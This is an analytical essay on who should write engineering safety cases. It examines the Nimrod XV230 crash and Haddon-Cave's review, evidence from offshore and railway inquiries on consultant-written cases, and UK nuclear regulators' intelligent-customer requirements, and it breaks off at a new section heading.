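By the third phase, the IPT had an unresolved hazard, a contractor's request for further work and a leak rate that service records contradicted. From November it also had a burst duct, and it could telephone Kinloss. None of this depended on BAE Systems being frank about its work, yet the IPT's own staff made the last error over H73.

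### Was the case "entirely outsourced"?

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the Ministry had "entirely outsourced" the Nimrod safety case to the original manufacturers, who took four years over it. But according to the Review, BAE Systems did Phases 1 and 2 and the IPT did Phase 3. BAE Systems says its work ended in 2004, so the four years must include the Ministry's part. The speech also dates the outsourcing to 2004–05, when BAE Systems was handing the work over to the IPT.

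According to *MASSC Issue 3*, the only computer terminal that gave full access to the Nimrod safety case was at BAE Systems' site in Chadderton, near Manchester. The Ministry of Defence had done some of the work on the case, but the contractor had the only complete working copy. Haddon-Cave wrote in the Review that the Integrated Project Team (IPT) had "outsourced its thinking", which is accurate even for the phase that the IPT carried out itself.

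But according to the Review's fuller account, the Ministry's own staff did the last part of the work and misjudged the hazard that mattered most. Bringing the work in-house is therefore not the obvious remedy it would be if the Ministry had contracted out everything. Having its own staff make the decisions does not help much if they have not read the reports and do not consult anyone who knows the aircraft.

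### The loss of XV230

XV230 had just refuelled in the air when the fire broke out. Investigators had to cut short their examination of the crash site because enemy forces were nearby. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, but the investigators had photographs and recording equipment from the aircraft. A Board of Inquiry examined the evidence for seven months, and air accident specialists in Britain and the United States confirmed its main conclusions.

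Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct in the starboard dry bay had ignited the fuel, but he was less certain where the fuel came from. The Board had treated an overflow during refuelling and a leaking coupling as equally probable. With new evidence, Haddon-Cave thought an overflow more likely than a leak. He thought a third possibility, that the duct itself failed and damaged a fuel coupling, was much less likely than either.

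In 2017 he called the loss "a pure technical failure". *MASSC Issue 3* states more precisely that it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing on the aircraft failed. The overflow valve may have released fuel as designed, and the duct was hot because it was working normally. The RAF had maintained the aircraft correctly and the crew had flown it correctly. If nothing failed, no pre-flight inspection for broken parts would have found the danger, which makes the missed chance to find it through the safety case more serious.

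Haddon-Cave's claim that a careful safety case would have saved XV230 depends on what the Ministry would have done in response. If the IPT had noticed the absurd leak rate, given H73 a higher grade and replaced the couplings, fuel could still have overflowed from the other tank and run back into the dry bay. The safety case had missed this possibility, even though it had happened in service. Shutting off the duct in flight would have removed the source of ignition for all three possible sources of fuel, including the overflow.

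## 2006 to 2010: what the Nimrod Review concluded and what the Ministry changed

The Defence Secretary announced an inquiry in December 2007, 15 months after the crash, and Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. His terms of reference, reproduced on the web page *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, were to examine the aircraft's safety arrangements since 1979 and "to assess where responsibility lies for any failures". He divided responsibility among the contractor, the customer and the independent adviser, and then examined why the Ministry had become such a poor customer. The Ministry set up a new safety regulator within six months of his report, but did not fully accept his advice to stop outsourcing safety cases.

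### How Haddon-Cave divided the responsibility

BAE Systems and the Ministry's project team, the IPT, each bore "substantial responsibility" for the failed safety case, and QinetiQ bore "a share", according to the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces. BAE Systems had planned the work badly, rushed it and cut corners, and had deliberately hidden from its customer how much work it had left undone. Haddon-Cave thought this raised "question marks about the prevailing ethical culture" at the company.

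He criticised the IPT mainly for failing to act as an "intelligent customer" at any stage. Human Factors 101 quotes him calling its monitoring of the outsourced work the "antonym of intelligent". The IPT always had the authority to refuse the work, but it had "outsourced its thinking" and so had no view of its own on which to base a refusal.

QinetiQ had signed off reports it had not read. Haddon-Cave called its approach "lax and compliant" and noted that its staff asked no intelligent questions at the main handover meetings.

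Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to recover the cost of the first two phases from BAE Systems. The Ministry accepted this in principle and passed the matter to its commercial and legal staff, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, which gives the Ministry's 2009 replies and outside auditors' 2012 findings.

BAE Systems apologised for its failings but said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ promised to learn from the report. BAE Systems' doubt was reasonable about the source of the fuel, but not about what ignited it. Neither question affects the criticism of the safety case, which would have left hazards unresolved even if XV230 had landed safely.

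### Why the Ministry had become a poor customer

Haddon-Cave called the IPT "sloppy and complacent", but he also thought the Ministry had made the team's job much harder. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* he traces the trouble to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, in which the government set out to modernise the armed forces and save money. He thought much of the review valuable and the reform of procurement long overdue, but he objected to the years of cuts and reorganisation that followed.

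In April 2000 the Ministry merged the logistics arms of the navy, army and air force into a single Defence Logistics Organisation. It was to cut costs by a fifth, saving £1.86 billion by 2005/06. By 2002 the programme had stalled, so more of the savings had to be made in the remaining years. The consultants McKinsey calculated that each day of delay cost £1.7 million and recommended cutting staff by 20 to 40 per cent, and the Ministry agreed. BAE Systems was then partway through its work on the Nimrod, and the people who were supposed to supervise it worked in the organisation making these cuts.

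The reorganisation also removed people who might have checked on the IPT. The Ministry had previously organised much of this work by function, with engineering and safety specialists working across many aircraft. It now created about 100 project teams, each with wide freedom to manage its own equipment, and removed layers of management that had audited and advised them. A project team is under pressure over time and cost every week, so someone outside the team has to keep asking about safety. Haddon-Cave argued that the new structure therefore needed more checks than the old one.

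The Ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety, and let full airworthiness audits lapse. The Inspectorate had set up the team that warned in 1998 about shrinking resources on the Nimrod, a warning that people in the Ministry had dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The leader of the Nimrod IPT later told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the Ministry removed a senior tier above the team.

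Meanwhile industry took over more of the work that people in uniform had done. The logistics organisation's 2002 programme aimed to move the organisation from "a predominantly Provider role to one of an intelligent Decider". This is close to being an intelligent customer, but the programme planned to achieve this with far fewer people.

In *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform*, Trevor Taylor of the defence think tank RUSI quotes four objections that Haddon-Cave made to outsourcing on this scale. Haddon-Cave said it weakened the Services' ability and confidence to think for themselves, undermined them as intelligent customers, drained skilled people into industry, and cost money that in-house work might have saved. The loss of skilled people makes the other problems worse, because staff follow the work to the contractor and the Services then need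 the contractor more. British Energy's English company had similarly hired back people it had just paid to leave.

Haddon-Cave judged these pressures "a significant causal factor" in the loss of XV230. He wrote that they partly explained the failures of people in the IPT but did not excuse them. He had evidence that the IPT was overstretched and that savings targets took up its leaders' attention, which helps explain how a team could accept reports without reading them properly. But the pressure did not make neglect unavoidable, only more likely, since the other project teams were going through the same upheaval and the Tornado safety case report of 2004 had an annex for unfinished work.

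It is harder still to say how much outsourcing contributed. Human Factors 101 lists 12 deep-seated causes that the Ministry shared with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Contracting out is one of them, alongside cuts, reorganisation, "PowerPoint engineering" and optimism from past success. Most of these were present at once at the Ministry, as they had been at Dounreay.

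### Did the decline start before 1998?

Some critics think Haddon-Cave started the story too late. The web page *Airworthiness delegation* objects to his description of the early to mid 1990s as a "golden period of airworthiness". It reproduces a letter from that period in which a senior officer ordered a director to act at once on any doubt about an aircraft's safety. The letter shows what the rules were, but not whether people followed them.

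In the pilots' forum thread *Haddon-Cave, Airworthiness, Sea King et al (merged)*, a contributor called tucumseh says that the Ministry's test establishment at Boscombe Down warned in 1993 that the Chinook HC Mk2 helicopter was "positively dangerous" and should not enter service, and that senior staff released it anyway. Tucumseh accuses Haddon-Cave of "simple deceit" for implying that the problem began in 1999. The account is angry and pseudonymous, and it carries little weight without documents.

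Haddon-Cave's own chapter offers better support for an earlier start. The Nimrod report he quotes is dated July 1998, nearly two years before the merged logistics organisation existed. It found low manning, declining experience and a force trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot", and it said that surveys over the previous two years had found the same. So the pressure on the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had begun by about 1996. This suggests that reversing the changes made after 1998 would not have been enough, though it doesn't prove that the Ministry's system for overseeing airworthiness was failing by 1996.

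### The Gray report's opposite remedy

The government had published another critical report on defence buying on 15 October 2009, 13 days before Haddon-Cave's. Bernard Gray, a former adviser to a Defence Secretary, wrote it. He was mainly concerned with equipment that arrived late and over budget. According to Taylor, he wanted stronger project teams and more power for finance officials, and scarcely mentioned safety.

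Gray believed that only the private sector could supply the talent for much of this work. He proposed that the government keep ownership of Defence Equipment and Support, formed in 2007 by merging the logistics and procurement organisations, but have a company run it. The government had rejected this idea by the time Taylor wrote.

Gray and Haddon-Cave both thought the Ministry was short of skilled people. Gray proposed bringing in a company that had the skills. Haddon-Cave thought the skills were in industry partly because the Ministry kept sending the work there, so another large contract would make the shortage worse. The two views are partly compatible, since a company might negotiate prices and schedules well while the Services continued to judge safety. But in Gray's model the same company would have managed the project teams, and it isn't obvious who in the Ministry could then have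 challenged the teams' safety cases.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended that the Ministry publish Gray's report without delay. The Ministry had just done so. The Ministry of Defence's promised response, *The Defence Strategy for Acquisition Reform* (2010), followed in February and included a chapter headed "A more capable organisation".

### A regulator and named duty holders

The Ministry's biggest reform was the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which began work on 1 April 2010. It writes the safety rules for military flying and audits those who must follow them. Haddon-Cave had asked for a regulator independent of the teams that manage aircraft and the commands that fly them. He also wanted engineers in airworthiness posts to be able to bypass their chain of command and go to the regulator. In 2012 the auditors confirmed that they could. But the regulator was itself short of staff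 and had never filled all its posts.

The Ministry also named "duty holders" for each part of military aviation, at the top of the service, in the operating command and at the unit. They are accountable for the risk to life from flying the aircraft. As in nuclear licensing, responsibility rests with the organisation that runs the hazardous activity. Haddon-Cave wanted every letter delegating airworthiness authority to make clear that the person delegating it remained responsible, and the Authority had issued new letters by 2012. Each service again appointed a chief engineer.

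These reforms restored much of the oversight that the Ministry had dismantled after 1998, but the Ministry was less willing to stop reorganising. Haddon-Cave wanted "change objectives" removed from officers' terms of appointment. The Ministry kept them where it thought they would improve the business and promised to remind staff to think about safety. It also rejected his suggestion that the "Director General Change" should become the "Director General Stability".

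Haddon-Cave's Recommendation 25.2 asked the Ministry to identify the skills and experience it needed to be an "intelligent customer" when dealing with industry. The Ministry promised to review the role of its staff in buying equipment. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel wrote that it had not established how effective those staff were as intelligent customers, which was outside the MAA's remit. The panel expected the Ministry to keep struggling to recruit and retain suitably qualified and experienced people. Most project teams told the auditors that they usually had enough staff, although this took constant managing. There was therefore very little evidence by then about whether the Ministry had become a better customer, although there was good evidence that it had built a regulator.

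### "Risk Cases" and the ban on outsourcing

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he thought the Ministry's were too long and written by the wrong people. He also thought that renaming them "Risk Cases" would remind everyone that their purpose was to manage risk. The table lists his first five recommendations on safety cases and what the Panel recorded as the outcome of each.

| | Haddon-Cave's recommendation | The Ministry's reply in 2009 | The position in 2012 |
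|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1 | Keep safety cases, but bring them in-house and slim them down, with a single case for each aircraft type, owned by the regulator | Agreed in principle, but duty holders would own the case once the aircraft was in service | The Panel had not examined in detail whether cases were shorter, and thought ownership might need clarifying |
| 22.2 | Rename them "Risk Cases" | Rejected, because a new name would add confusion | Old name still in use |
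| 22.3 | The regulator or the Services should write and maintain them, and industry should not | Agreed in principle, but industry would still provide the initial design safety case | New regulations in force |
| 22.4 | Give front-line maintainers and operators a major role | Agreed | More of them involved, but "still an evolving area" |
| 22.5 | Redraft the Ministry's procedures to reflect these principles | Agreed, as a priority | New regulations issued, though people might take time to adjust to them |

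Haddon-Cave summed up his principles in the acronym SHAPED. A safety case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Four or five of these are about length and readability, and address his complaint that nobody had read the Nimrod reports. But a short case can leave out the assumptions that a later reader most needs, such as the belief that the Nimrod's hot duct was used only while the engines were starting.

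The Ministry did not fully adopt "home-grown", the principle that bears on outsourcing. Manufacturers would still write the initial design safety case. The Ministry would take over compiling the full case, using the manufacturer's design evidence along with incident reports, records of in-service faults and information about human error. Someone independent would then check the case, and the MAA would audit the process.

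There is a reasonable argument for this compromise. The manufacturer of a new aircraft knows why each pipe is where it is, and the Services have not yet flown it. A strict ban would have made the Ministry either reconstruct the manufacturer's knowledge at great expense or do without it. The argument is weaker for an aircraft like the Nimrod, which the RAF had been flying and repairing for decades when work on its safety case began.

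If the Ministry had followed its new procedure in 2001, BAE Systems would have supplied the design evidence, and the Ministry would have compared it with the RAF's fault records. That comparison should have led the Ministry to reject the safety case's estimate of fuel leaks. But someone would still have had to make the comparison, and the IPT's own staff failed to do that in the third phase, so Recommendation 22.4 mattered at least as much as the ban.

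Taylor had predicted that Haddon-Cave's wider message would have "limited prospects" because the government was so committed to outsourcing. He was partly right about safety cases. The Ministry took back ownership of the safety case once an aircraft was in service, but left much of the early thinking to industry. The Panel's remark about ownership suggests the handover from the design case to the operator's case was still a weak point.

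### Who is responsible for a military safety case now

Regulatory Article 1205 is now the rule on safety cases for military aircraft, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains how to follow it. The people accountable for the risk to life from operating an aircraft must use a safety case to show how they manage that risk. While the Ministry is still buying the aircraft, the senior responsible owner, the one person accountable for the whole programme, also has duties under the rule. The rule establishes who must answer for the case, but a contractor can still write parts of it.

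In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer argues that the design is safe, the maintenance organisation that its maintenance is safe, and the airline that its operations are safe. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. A military aircraft may do very different work from one year to the next, so the Authority wants a single case that covers equipment, training, people and procedures.

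The manual also shows that one of Haddon-Cave's smaller proposals did not last. He wanted a Risk Case defined simply as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable), and the Panel recorded this in 2012 as part of the regulations. But the manual uses the fuller definition, a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety. This requires more of the author, because a reader can test each step of an argument but has to take a confirmation largely on trust.

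Practice took longer to change than the rules. In the manual, the Authority admits that management of these cases has often been "equipment-centric" and led by the delivery teams in Defence Equipment and Support. Those teams were part of the Ministry, so even an in-house case could have too little input from the people who flew the aircraft. Too many cases collected safety evidence without an argument to connect it. The Authority's audits had found that people did not properly understand how to develop or use a safety case, especially while the Ministry was buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. The Authority commissioned a study, which reported in October 2016, and adopted its recommendations that cases be built around an argument and maintained throughout an aircraft's life.

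## What an owner loses when consultants write the case

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to stop having industry write its safety cases, and the Ministry only partly agreed. Whether he was right depends on what an owner loses when outsiders write them. The owner could plausibly lose six things: what its people learn by doing the analysis, facts that only operators and maintainers know, the staff's commitment to the safety measures, the ability to challenge assumptions, the ability to update the case, and candour. An owner that works closely with its consultants can probably avoid most of these losses, but the learning is the hardest to keep. The evidence is mostly testimony from experienced people, and even the largest survey reported no comparison between consultant-written and in-house cases.

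### What Lord Cullen heard about consultants

After two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London in 1999, Lord Cullen's inquiry heard evidence on how railway companies wrote their safety cases. Haddon-Cave reviewed this evidence in his 2017 speech. Mr Brown, the Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways, told the inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". He said he knew from personal experience that the process would not work unless people did it in-house and involved "all parties".

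Whether an organisation writes its own safety case is separate from whether it involves its staff. A head-office safety department can write a case without speaking to any train drivers, while a consultant can spend a month riding in the cab. Brown blamed the failure of safety messages to reach staff at every level on not involving everybody and on documents that people did not find accessible or helpful, and an in-house author can make both mistakes.

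Lord Cullen had also commissioned a report from the consultancy Entec. Entec argued that employees who helped produce a safety case, "rather than just being told about it", would have "ownership" of it, which could strengthen their commitment to its arguments. Some senior executives told the inquiry that the value of their employees' contributions had surprised them.

An inspector sees the cases of many companies, so Brown's opinion is worth having. But the passages that Haddon-Cave quotes include no count of good and bad cases, and Entec's wording ("would have", "can bring") reads more like a sensible prediction than a measurement.

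Haddon-Cave's own list of twelve shortcomings in military safety cases is similar evidence. He spent some 20 months on his inquiry and interviewed hundreds of witnesses, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, but he listed the shortcomings without figures for how common each was. Only one of the twelve is outsourcing itself. He also recommended Tim Kelly's 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?", in which Kelly, also writing as a specialist, warns authors and readers about seven traps.

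The evidence for safety cases in general has a similar weakness. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) note in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that proponents have relied on theories of argument and on "plausible, common-sense arguments".

### The offshore survey of 1995

The most systematic evidence comes from the North Sea. In July 1988 a disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the disaster too, and his recommendations resulted in regulations that required a safety case for every offshore installation in British waters. The regulations took effect in May 1993. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported the results of five studies.

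Researchers from the University of Aberdeen did three of the studies. Between February and April 1995 they interviewed 78 managers in 25 companies: 16 oil and gas companies, five drilling companies and four contractors. They also gave questionnaires to workers who were about to fly offshore, and 1,102 came back. One of their research questions was how companies absorbed the lessons of safety case work when external consultants did it.

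The researchers found that companies often hired outsiders for only one part of the safety case, the quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which estimates how likely serious accidents are and how many people they might kill. Most companies had contracted this part out, mainly because they lacked the expertise or the staff. By 1995 many had moved away from relying on contractors. In-house specialists were more likely than contractors to understand how the QRA fitted into the company's operations, and they were still there to advise on problems after submitting their report. The researchers expected companies to do more of the work in-house in the next round of safety cases.

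This is better evidence than a witness's opinion, because the companies had changed what they did. But a deadline may explain part of the change. Cases for all 216 existing installations had been due by November 1993, and companies may have hired help to meet that date, then stopped when the rush was over. The researchers also relied on managers' accounts of their own decisions, and had no time to check these against documents or working practice.

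### Why companies hire consultants

The offshore companies' main reason for hiring consultants was a good one, since a company with a single platform could not easily keep a QRA specialist busy. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases cost far too much for the risks they dealt with, but it is also expensive to employ a specialist who has no work for two years out of three.

The survey found that 19 companies spent £29.9 million on external consultants and £85.6 million on internal management between 1988 and 1992 in response to Piper Alpha, so consultants received about a quarter of the combined total. These sums covered more than safety cases. HSE also put the cost of preparing safety cases from 1992 to 1995 at £134.5 million for the same companies, but did not divide it between consultants and staff. Three smaller companies were too busy to take part, so the survey is weakest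 on the companies that probably needed consultants most.

Consultants also see many sites. HSE's assessors found two drilling rigs whose mud/gas separators, which remove gas from drilling fluid, did not meet UK standards. If the rigs had different owners, a consultant who had worked on one would have known to check the separator on the other. An engineer who had spent a career on that second rig might have thought its separator was normal.

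Bought-in analysis also seems to have done some good. Managers said that QRA had identified risks they had not known about. HSE compared risk before and after planned improvements in 13 safety cases that had enough figures, and the expected number of deaths fell from four to 1.19 a year. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. These are estimates, and HSE warned against giving the regulations all the credit. It didn't say who had done the calculations, but most companies had contracted this work out, so consultants probably did some of them. Brown's "completely ineffective" therefore looks too strong, at least for the oil industry.

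### Learning from the analysis

An analyst who studies how fire could spread through a platform considers dozens of possible fires and rules most of them out. The report describes the few that remain. The reasons for dismissing the others may exist only in the analyst's memory or notes. If, two years later, a manager wants to move a pump, the analyst might remember that one of the dismissed fires was impossible only because of where the pump stood, but a company that bought the report from a consultant would have to know to ask the analyst.

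Kelly called the belief that the aim is to produce a document "the biggest bear-trap". A contract makes this mistake easier to make, because a company can order, receive and pay for a document, while understanding is hard to bill for. In-house authors can make the same mistake. Kelly also warned of cases that had become routine, with a show of detail in place of a convincing argument, and Haddon-Cave found cases that people had written only to comply with the rules.

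A later survey offers some support for the idea that a company learns from writing. HSE sent questionnaires to 303 sites in a study of those newly covered by COMAH, the onshore rules on major accident hazards. Half replied, and the researchers also did 43 interviews. According to HSE's *Safety report regime*, 90 per cent of the sites had changed their arrangements because of the rules, and 55 per cent said the changes would otherwise have come much later or not at all. HSE thought that writing a safety report helped a site see what it needed to change, although the writing could also delay the changes. A consultant's report might have pointed to the same changes, however.

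Some of this loss does come from having outsiders write the case. A client's engineer who attends the hazard workshops and argues over the drafts will learn a good deal, but will not have tried the approaches that failed. In 1999, NII made the same point about "hands on" practice.

### What operators and maintainers know

Haddon-Cave complained that consultants wrote military safety cases in back offices, that they knew little about operating or maintaining the aircraft, and that some might never have seen the type they were writing about. Safety cases for older aircraft often amounted to "archaeological exercises" in design documents from decades earlier. They described the aircraft as designed and left out how it had aged.

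An owner can send a consultant its drawings in an afternoon, but it has no complete record of what its operators have learned, such as what the night shift knows about a sticking valve. Sir Clive Loader, who led the RAF's Air Command, said that any review of the Nimrod safety case must involve air and ground crews because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

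The offshore survey suggests that writing the case in-house is not enough to involve these people. Companies often contracted out nothing except the QRA, yet the workforce as a whole was "relatively unlikely" to have taken any active part in safety case work. The regulations required companies to consult safety representatives, and most companies seem to have done no more than that. Of the few other workers who took part, about half had commented on a draft and half had helped prepare the case.

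Knowledge of the plant is lost mainly when the client does not involve its own people. Consultants do start with less of this knowledge, since they don't hear about a faulty valve over lunch, but a client can require them to inspect the plant and interview each shift. The Nimrod team's own staff graded the fire hazard without using what the maintainers knew about leaks.

### Commitment to the safety measures

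Entec's argument about "ownership" is plausible. A worker who helped work out why only one pump may run at a time knows what could go wrong if two run, and will probably take the rule more seriously than someone who only read it on a card.

More than 90 per cent of the workers in the offshore survey chose a correct definition of a safety case. But almost a quarter thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to companies, and more than a fifth thought HSE was responsible for producing them. Workers who think the regulator wrote the case are unlikely to feel that it belongs to them. About a third of safety representatives felt poorly informed about the case for their own installation.

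Yet 72 per cent said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. Workers can evidently trust a safety case they had no part in writing. But a worker can be confident without being committed, and may feel confident because he assumes that somebody else has dealt with the problem.

The survey did not test whether workers followed safety measures more carefully when they had helped to choose them, so the claim about commitment rests only on testimony. If the claim is true, it is a reason to involve staff, whoever writes the case. Consultants can hold workshops with the crew, and writing the case in-house does not rule out the obscure language that Haddon-Cave found in military cases.

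### Challenging the assumptions

A safety case needs one person who can build the argument and another who can attack it. Kelly thought the second was too often missing. In principle, hiring a consultant should help, because it frees the client's own engineers to act as critics.

The offshore companies mostly hired consultants because they lacked the expertise themselves, and a company that can't do a risk assessment may struggle to find the mistakes in one. ONR's guidance allows for some lack of expertise, as long as the client can question the work. Some offshore managers could at least do that, since they found QRA results hard to accept when these conflicted with their own operating experience. Either side might have been wrong, but such disagreements are useful because someone then has to find out whether the analyst missed a fact or the manager underestimated a risk.

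The form of the document can discourage questions. Haddon-Cave found cases that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. He also warned about Goal Structured Notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree of claims and evidence, and said he had seen charts yards long. Kelly thought that complex coloured diagrams gave both authors and readers too much confidence. A reader who already knows the three or four things most likely to kill people can look for them on the chart, but other readers may be impressed by it without questioning it.

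Auditors do not necessarily make up for a weak client. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told Lord Cullen that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about military audits.

Offshore, HSE's assessors found problems the companies had missed or let through. In a limited sample of cases, about 40 per cent of their formal queries concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment, which includes the work most companies had contracted out. Another 45 per cent concerned engineering. One drilling rig's case had "fundamental flaws" in its QRA. HSE did not separate consultants' errors from the companies' own, so these figures cannot show that consultants did worse work.

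Another early problem was that the parts of a case did not fit together. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, many cases failed to link the hazards to the risk assessment and then to the planned improvements, partly because different people, including consultants, had written different sections. Two in-house departments could create the same problem, but when a consultant has seen only one section, somebody at the client has to read the whole case.

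### Keeping the case up to date

A consultant's job usually ends when the client accepts the safety case, but the plant keeps changing. By then, the person who knew which claim depended on which valve is working for somebody else. This was one reason the offshore companies wanted their own specialists. A client can pay a consultant to stay available, but its own staff still have to notice when the plant changes.

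Kelly and Haddon-Cave both described safety cases that sat on a shelf after completion. Offshore operators cannot rely on the regulator to prompt them to revisit a case. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, explain that the regulator accepts a case for the life of the installation, and after that can comment only on material changes or on an operator's failure to follow its case.

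A long safety case is harder to update. Haddon-Cave thought that consultants padded military cases to justify their invoices and to give the report a "thud factor" when it landed on a desk. Thompson and Taylor, who work for the consultancy ERM in Aberdeen, mostly blame the rules for 800-page offshore cases. The offshore safety case regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Each of the regulator's specialists wants detail on their own subject, and the case must also cover matters such as lavatories and washbasins.

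As consultants, Thompson and Taylor have an obvious reason to blame the regulator for the length of their reports, but they also question their own trade by asking whether safety cases are "simply a tool for keeping consultants and others busy in well-paid jobs". Their paper is an opinion piece without survey data. If they are right that the rules require so much detail, an in-house author would have to write about the washbasins too. They suggest a second, shorter version of the case for the workforce, which might get more use, but the operator would have to keep both documents up to date.

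### Candour

A consultant who concludes that a plant needs an expensive rebuild has to tell the client, who pays the bill and may be choosing somebody for the next job. This can influence the consultant even if nobody asks for a favourable answer. Haddon-Cave wrote that compliance-driven cases tended to give "the answer which the customer or designer wants", that the aircraft was safe. He thought too many cases were written to argue for safety, with no examination of why a hazard might make the aircraft unsafe.

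Employees are under pressure too, and an engineer with one employer may have more to lose than a consultant with many clients. In the "apologetic" safety case, one of Kelly's traps, developers explain away faults in their own system because a redesign would cost too much. An in-house author of the Nimrod case would probably have shared the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

Independence is therefore one of the better arguments for consultants, but some consultants are more independent than others. A firm that does not depend on the client's business is well placed to report bad news. BAE Systems was poorly placed to do so because its predecessors had designed the aircraft. Neither Haddon-Cave's list nor the offshore survey measured whether outsiders or employees were more candid.

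HSE itself used outsiders, the Aberdeen researchers, partly to encourage frank answers. It had no part in choosing the companies, and the researchers removed names from the results before HSE saw them. An owner can't commission an anonymous safety case for its own plant, but it could have the consultant report to someone other than the manager whose schedule depends on the answer.

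## What UK nuclear regulation requires today

ONR lets outsiders write a safety case as long as the licensee can check and challenge their work, which is a looser rule than Haddon-Cave's. ONR's guide on core safety and intelligent customer capabilities sets out this position, and ONR still cited the current version (issue 7.2, July 2024) in its new safety case guide in June 2026. Inspections in 2025 and 2026 found some weaknesses in training and competence, but these are only indirect evidence of how well licensees can challenge a contractor's analysis.

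### What is law and what is guidance

The Nuclear Installations Act requires ONR to attach conditions to nuclear site licences. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists 36 standard conditions, which bind the licensee. HSE introduced Condition 36 in 1999 to control staff cuts and reorganisations. It requires the licensee to have "adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation and "adequate arrangements" to control changes that may affect safety.

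Condition 36 does not use the term "intelligent customer", but it does use the word "adequate", and ONR's guides for inspectors include the idea in their description of what an adequate organisation usually looks like. *LC 36*, ONR's guide to inspecting this condition, describes its advice as "not exhaustive or mandatory", so a licensee can organise itself differently. It must then persuade the inspector that its own way is good enough, and most companies probably find it easier to follow the guide.

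Some conditions also cover work that contractors do elsewhere. Condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that may affect safety, and ONR applies this to contractors "wherever in the world they happen to be". An analyst who drafts part of a British safety case in an office in Lyon therefore has to be as well qualified as an employee in the same role, and the licensee has to keep records that prove it.

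### The people a licensee must keep

"Core safety capability" is ONR's term for the knowledge, experience and resources that a licensee must keep in-house to control nuclear safety at all times. It covers engineers, operators and managers. Their posts form part of what ONR now calls the licensee's nuclear baseline.

The core safety capability must include an intelligent customer function, which handles work bought from contractors, and a design authority, which holds the knowledge needed to keep the plant's design and safety basis sound. If a contractor proposes a new type of pump, the intelligent customer checks whether the contractor analysed the right pump and did so properly, while the design authority considers how the pump would affect the rest of the plant and can refuse it.

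According to ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the design authority should be independent of the people who run the plant, report to the board, and have the authority to recommend that the plant stop operating. Once a plant is running, the operations side ordinarily owns the safety case, so the design authority gives the licensee an internal critic of the case.

A licensee also has to work out how many people it needs. ONR does not accept a full organisation chart as proof that it has enough, because someone can hold a post and have no time to do the job. In *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), ONR tells licensees to allow for leave, training, sickness and any other duties. Suppose checking contractors' work takes 390 person-days a year, and each engineer has 260 working days but spends a quarter of them on leave, training and sickness. Each engineer then has 195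 days left, so the licensee needs two. If each also spends half of those days on commercial work, it needs four.

ONR also wants licensees to monitor backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of work. Many people at British Energy's English company worked long hours without recording them, so the company would have struggled to produce figures on excessive hours, and an inspector would have learned something from the missing data.

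### The seven principles

ONR's guide sets out seven principles on the use of contractors. The table outlines each one, with some of the evidence that inspectors look for.

| | What the licensee has to do | Evidence an inspector looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep a core safety capability | A justification for its size, and regular reviews by the board |
| 2 | Stay accountable for nuclear safety and in control of it, including in contractors' work | A clear line of responsibility from the board down to each contract |
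| 3 | Follow a company policy on what to do in-house and what to buy, which takes account of nuclear safety | Managers who can justify how far they rely on contractors, and decisions that followed the policy |
| 4 | Keep an intelligent customer capability for all contracted work that may affect nuclear safety | Competent people formally appointed to the role, and examples of what they did on real contracts |
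| 5 | Hire only competent contractors with enough resources and a sound management system | Records of how it assessed bids, and of what it did about poor performance |
| 6 | Make sure that contractors' staff understand how their work affects nuclear safety | Proper inductions, agreed lines of communication, and checks that subcontractors have understood |
| 7 | Make sure that the work meets the required standard in practice | Monitoring that suits the risk and the contractor's record |

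ONR uses "shall" for licensees in the second and seventh principles, presumably because these restate legal duties, and "should" in the other five.

Under the third principle, ONR recognises that an established licensee's use of contractors may have grown without a coherent policy, as it did at British Energy. Such a licensee has to justify that use retrospectively. Commercial considerations may influence its choice between employees and contractors, but they should not outweigh safety.

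ONR allows licensees to supervise some contractors more lightly than others, depending on the risk of the work and the contractor's past performance. This is sensible, since licensees don't have time to supervise everything equally closely. But a contractor's record depends partly on how closely the licensee checked its work, so a contractor may have few recorded faults because the licensee never read its reports.

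The sixth principle includes a warning against unnecessarily long supply chains. If the licensee hires a firm that hires a second firm that hires an analyst, a simple question about the density of a liquid has to pass through two companies before it reaches the analyst, who knows the answer.

### Checking a safety case that somebody else wrote

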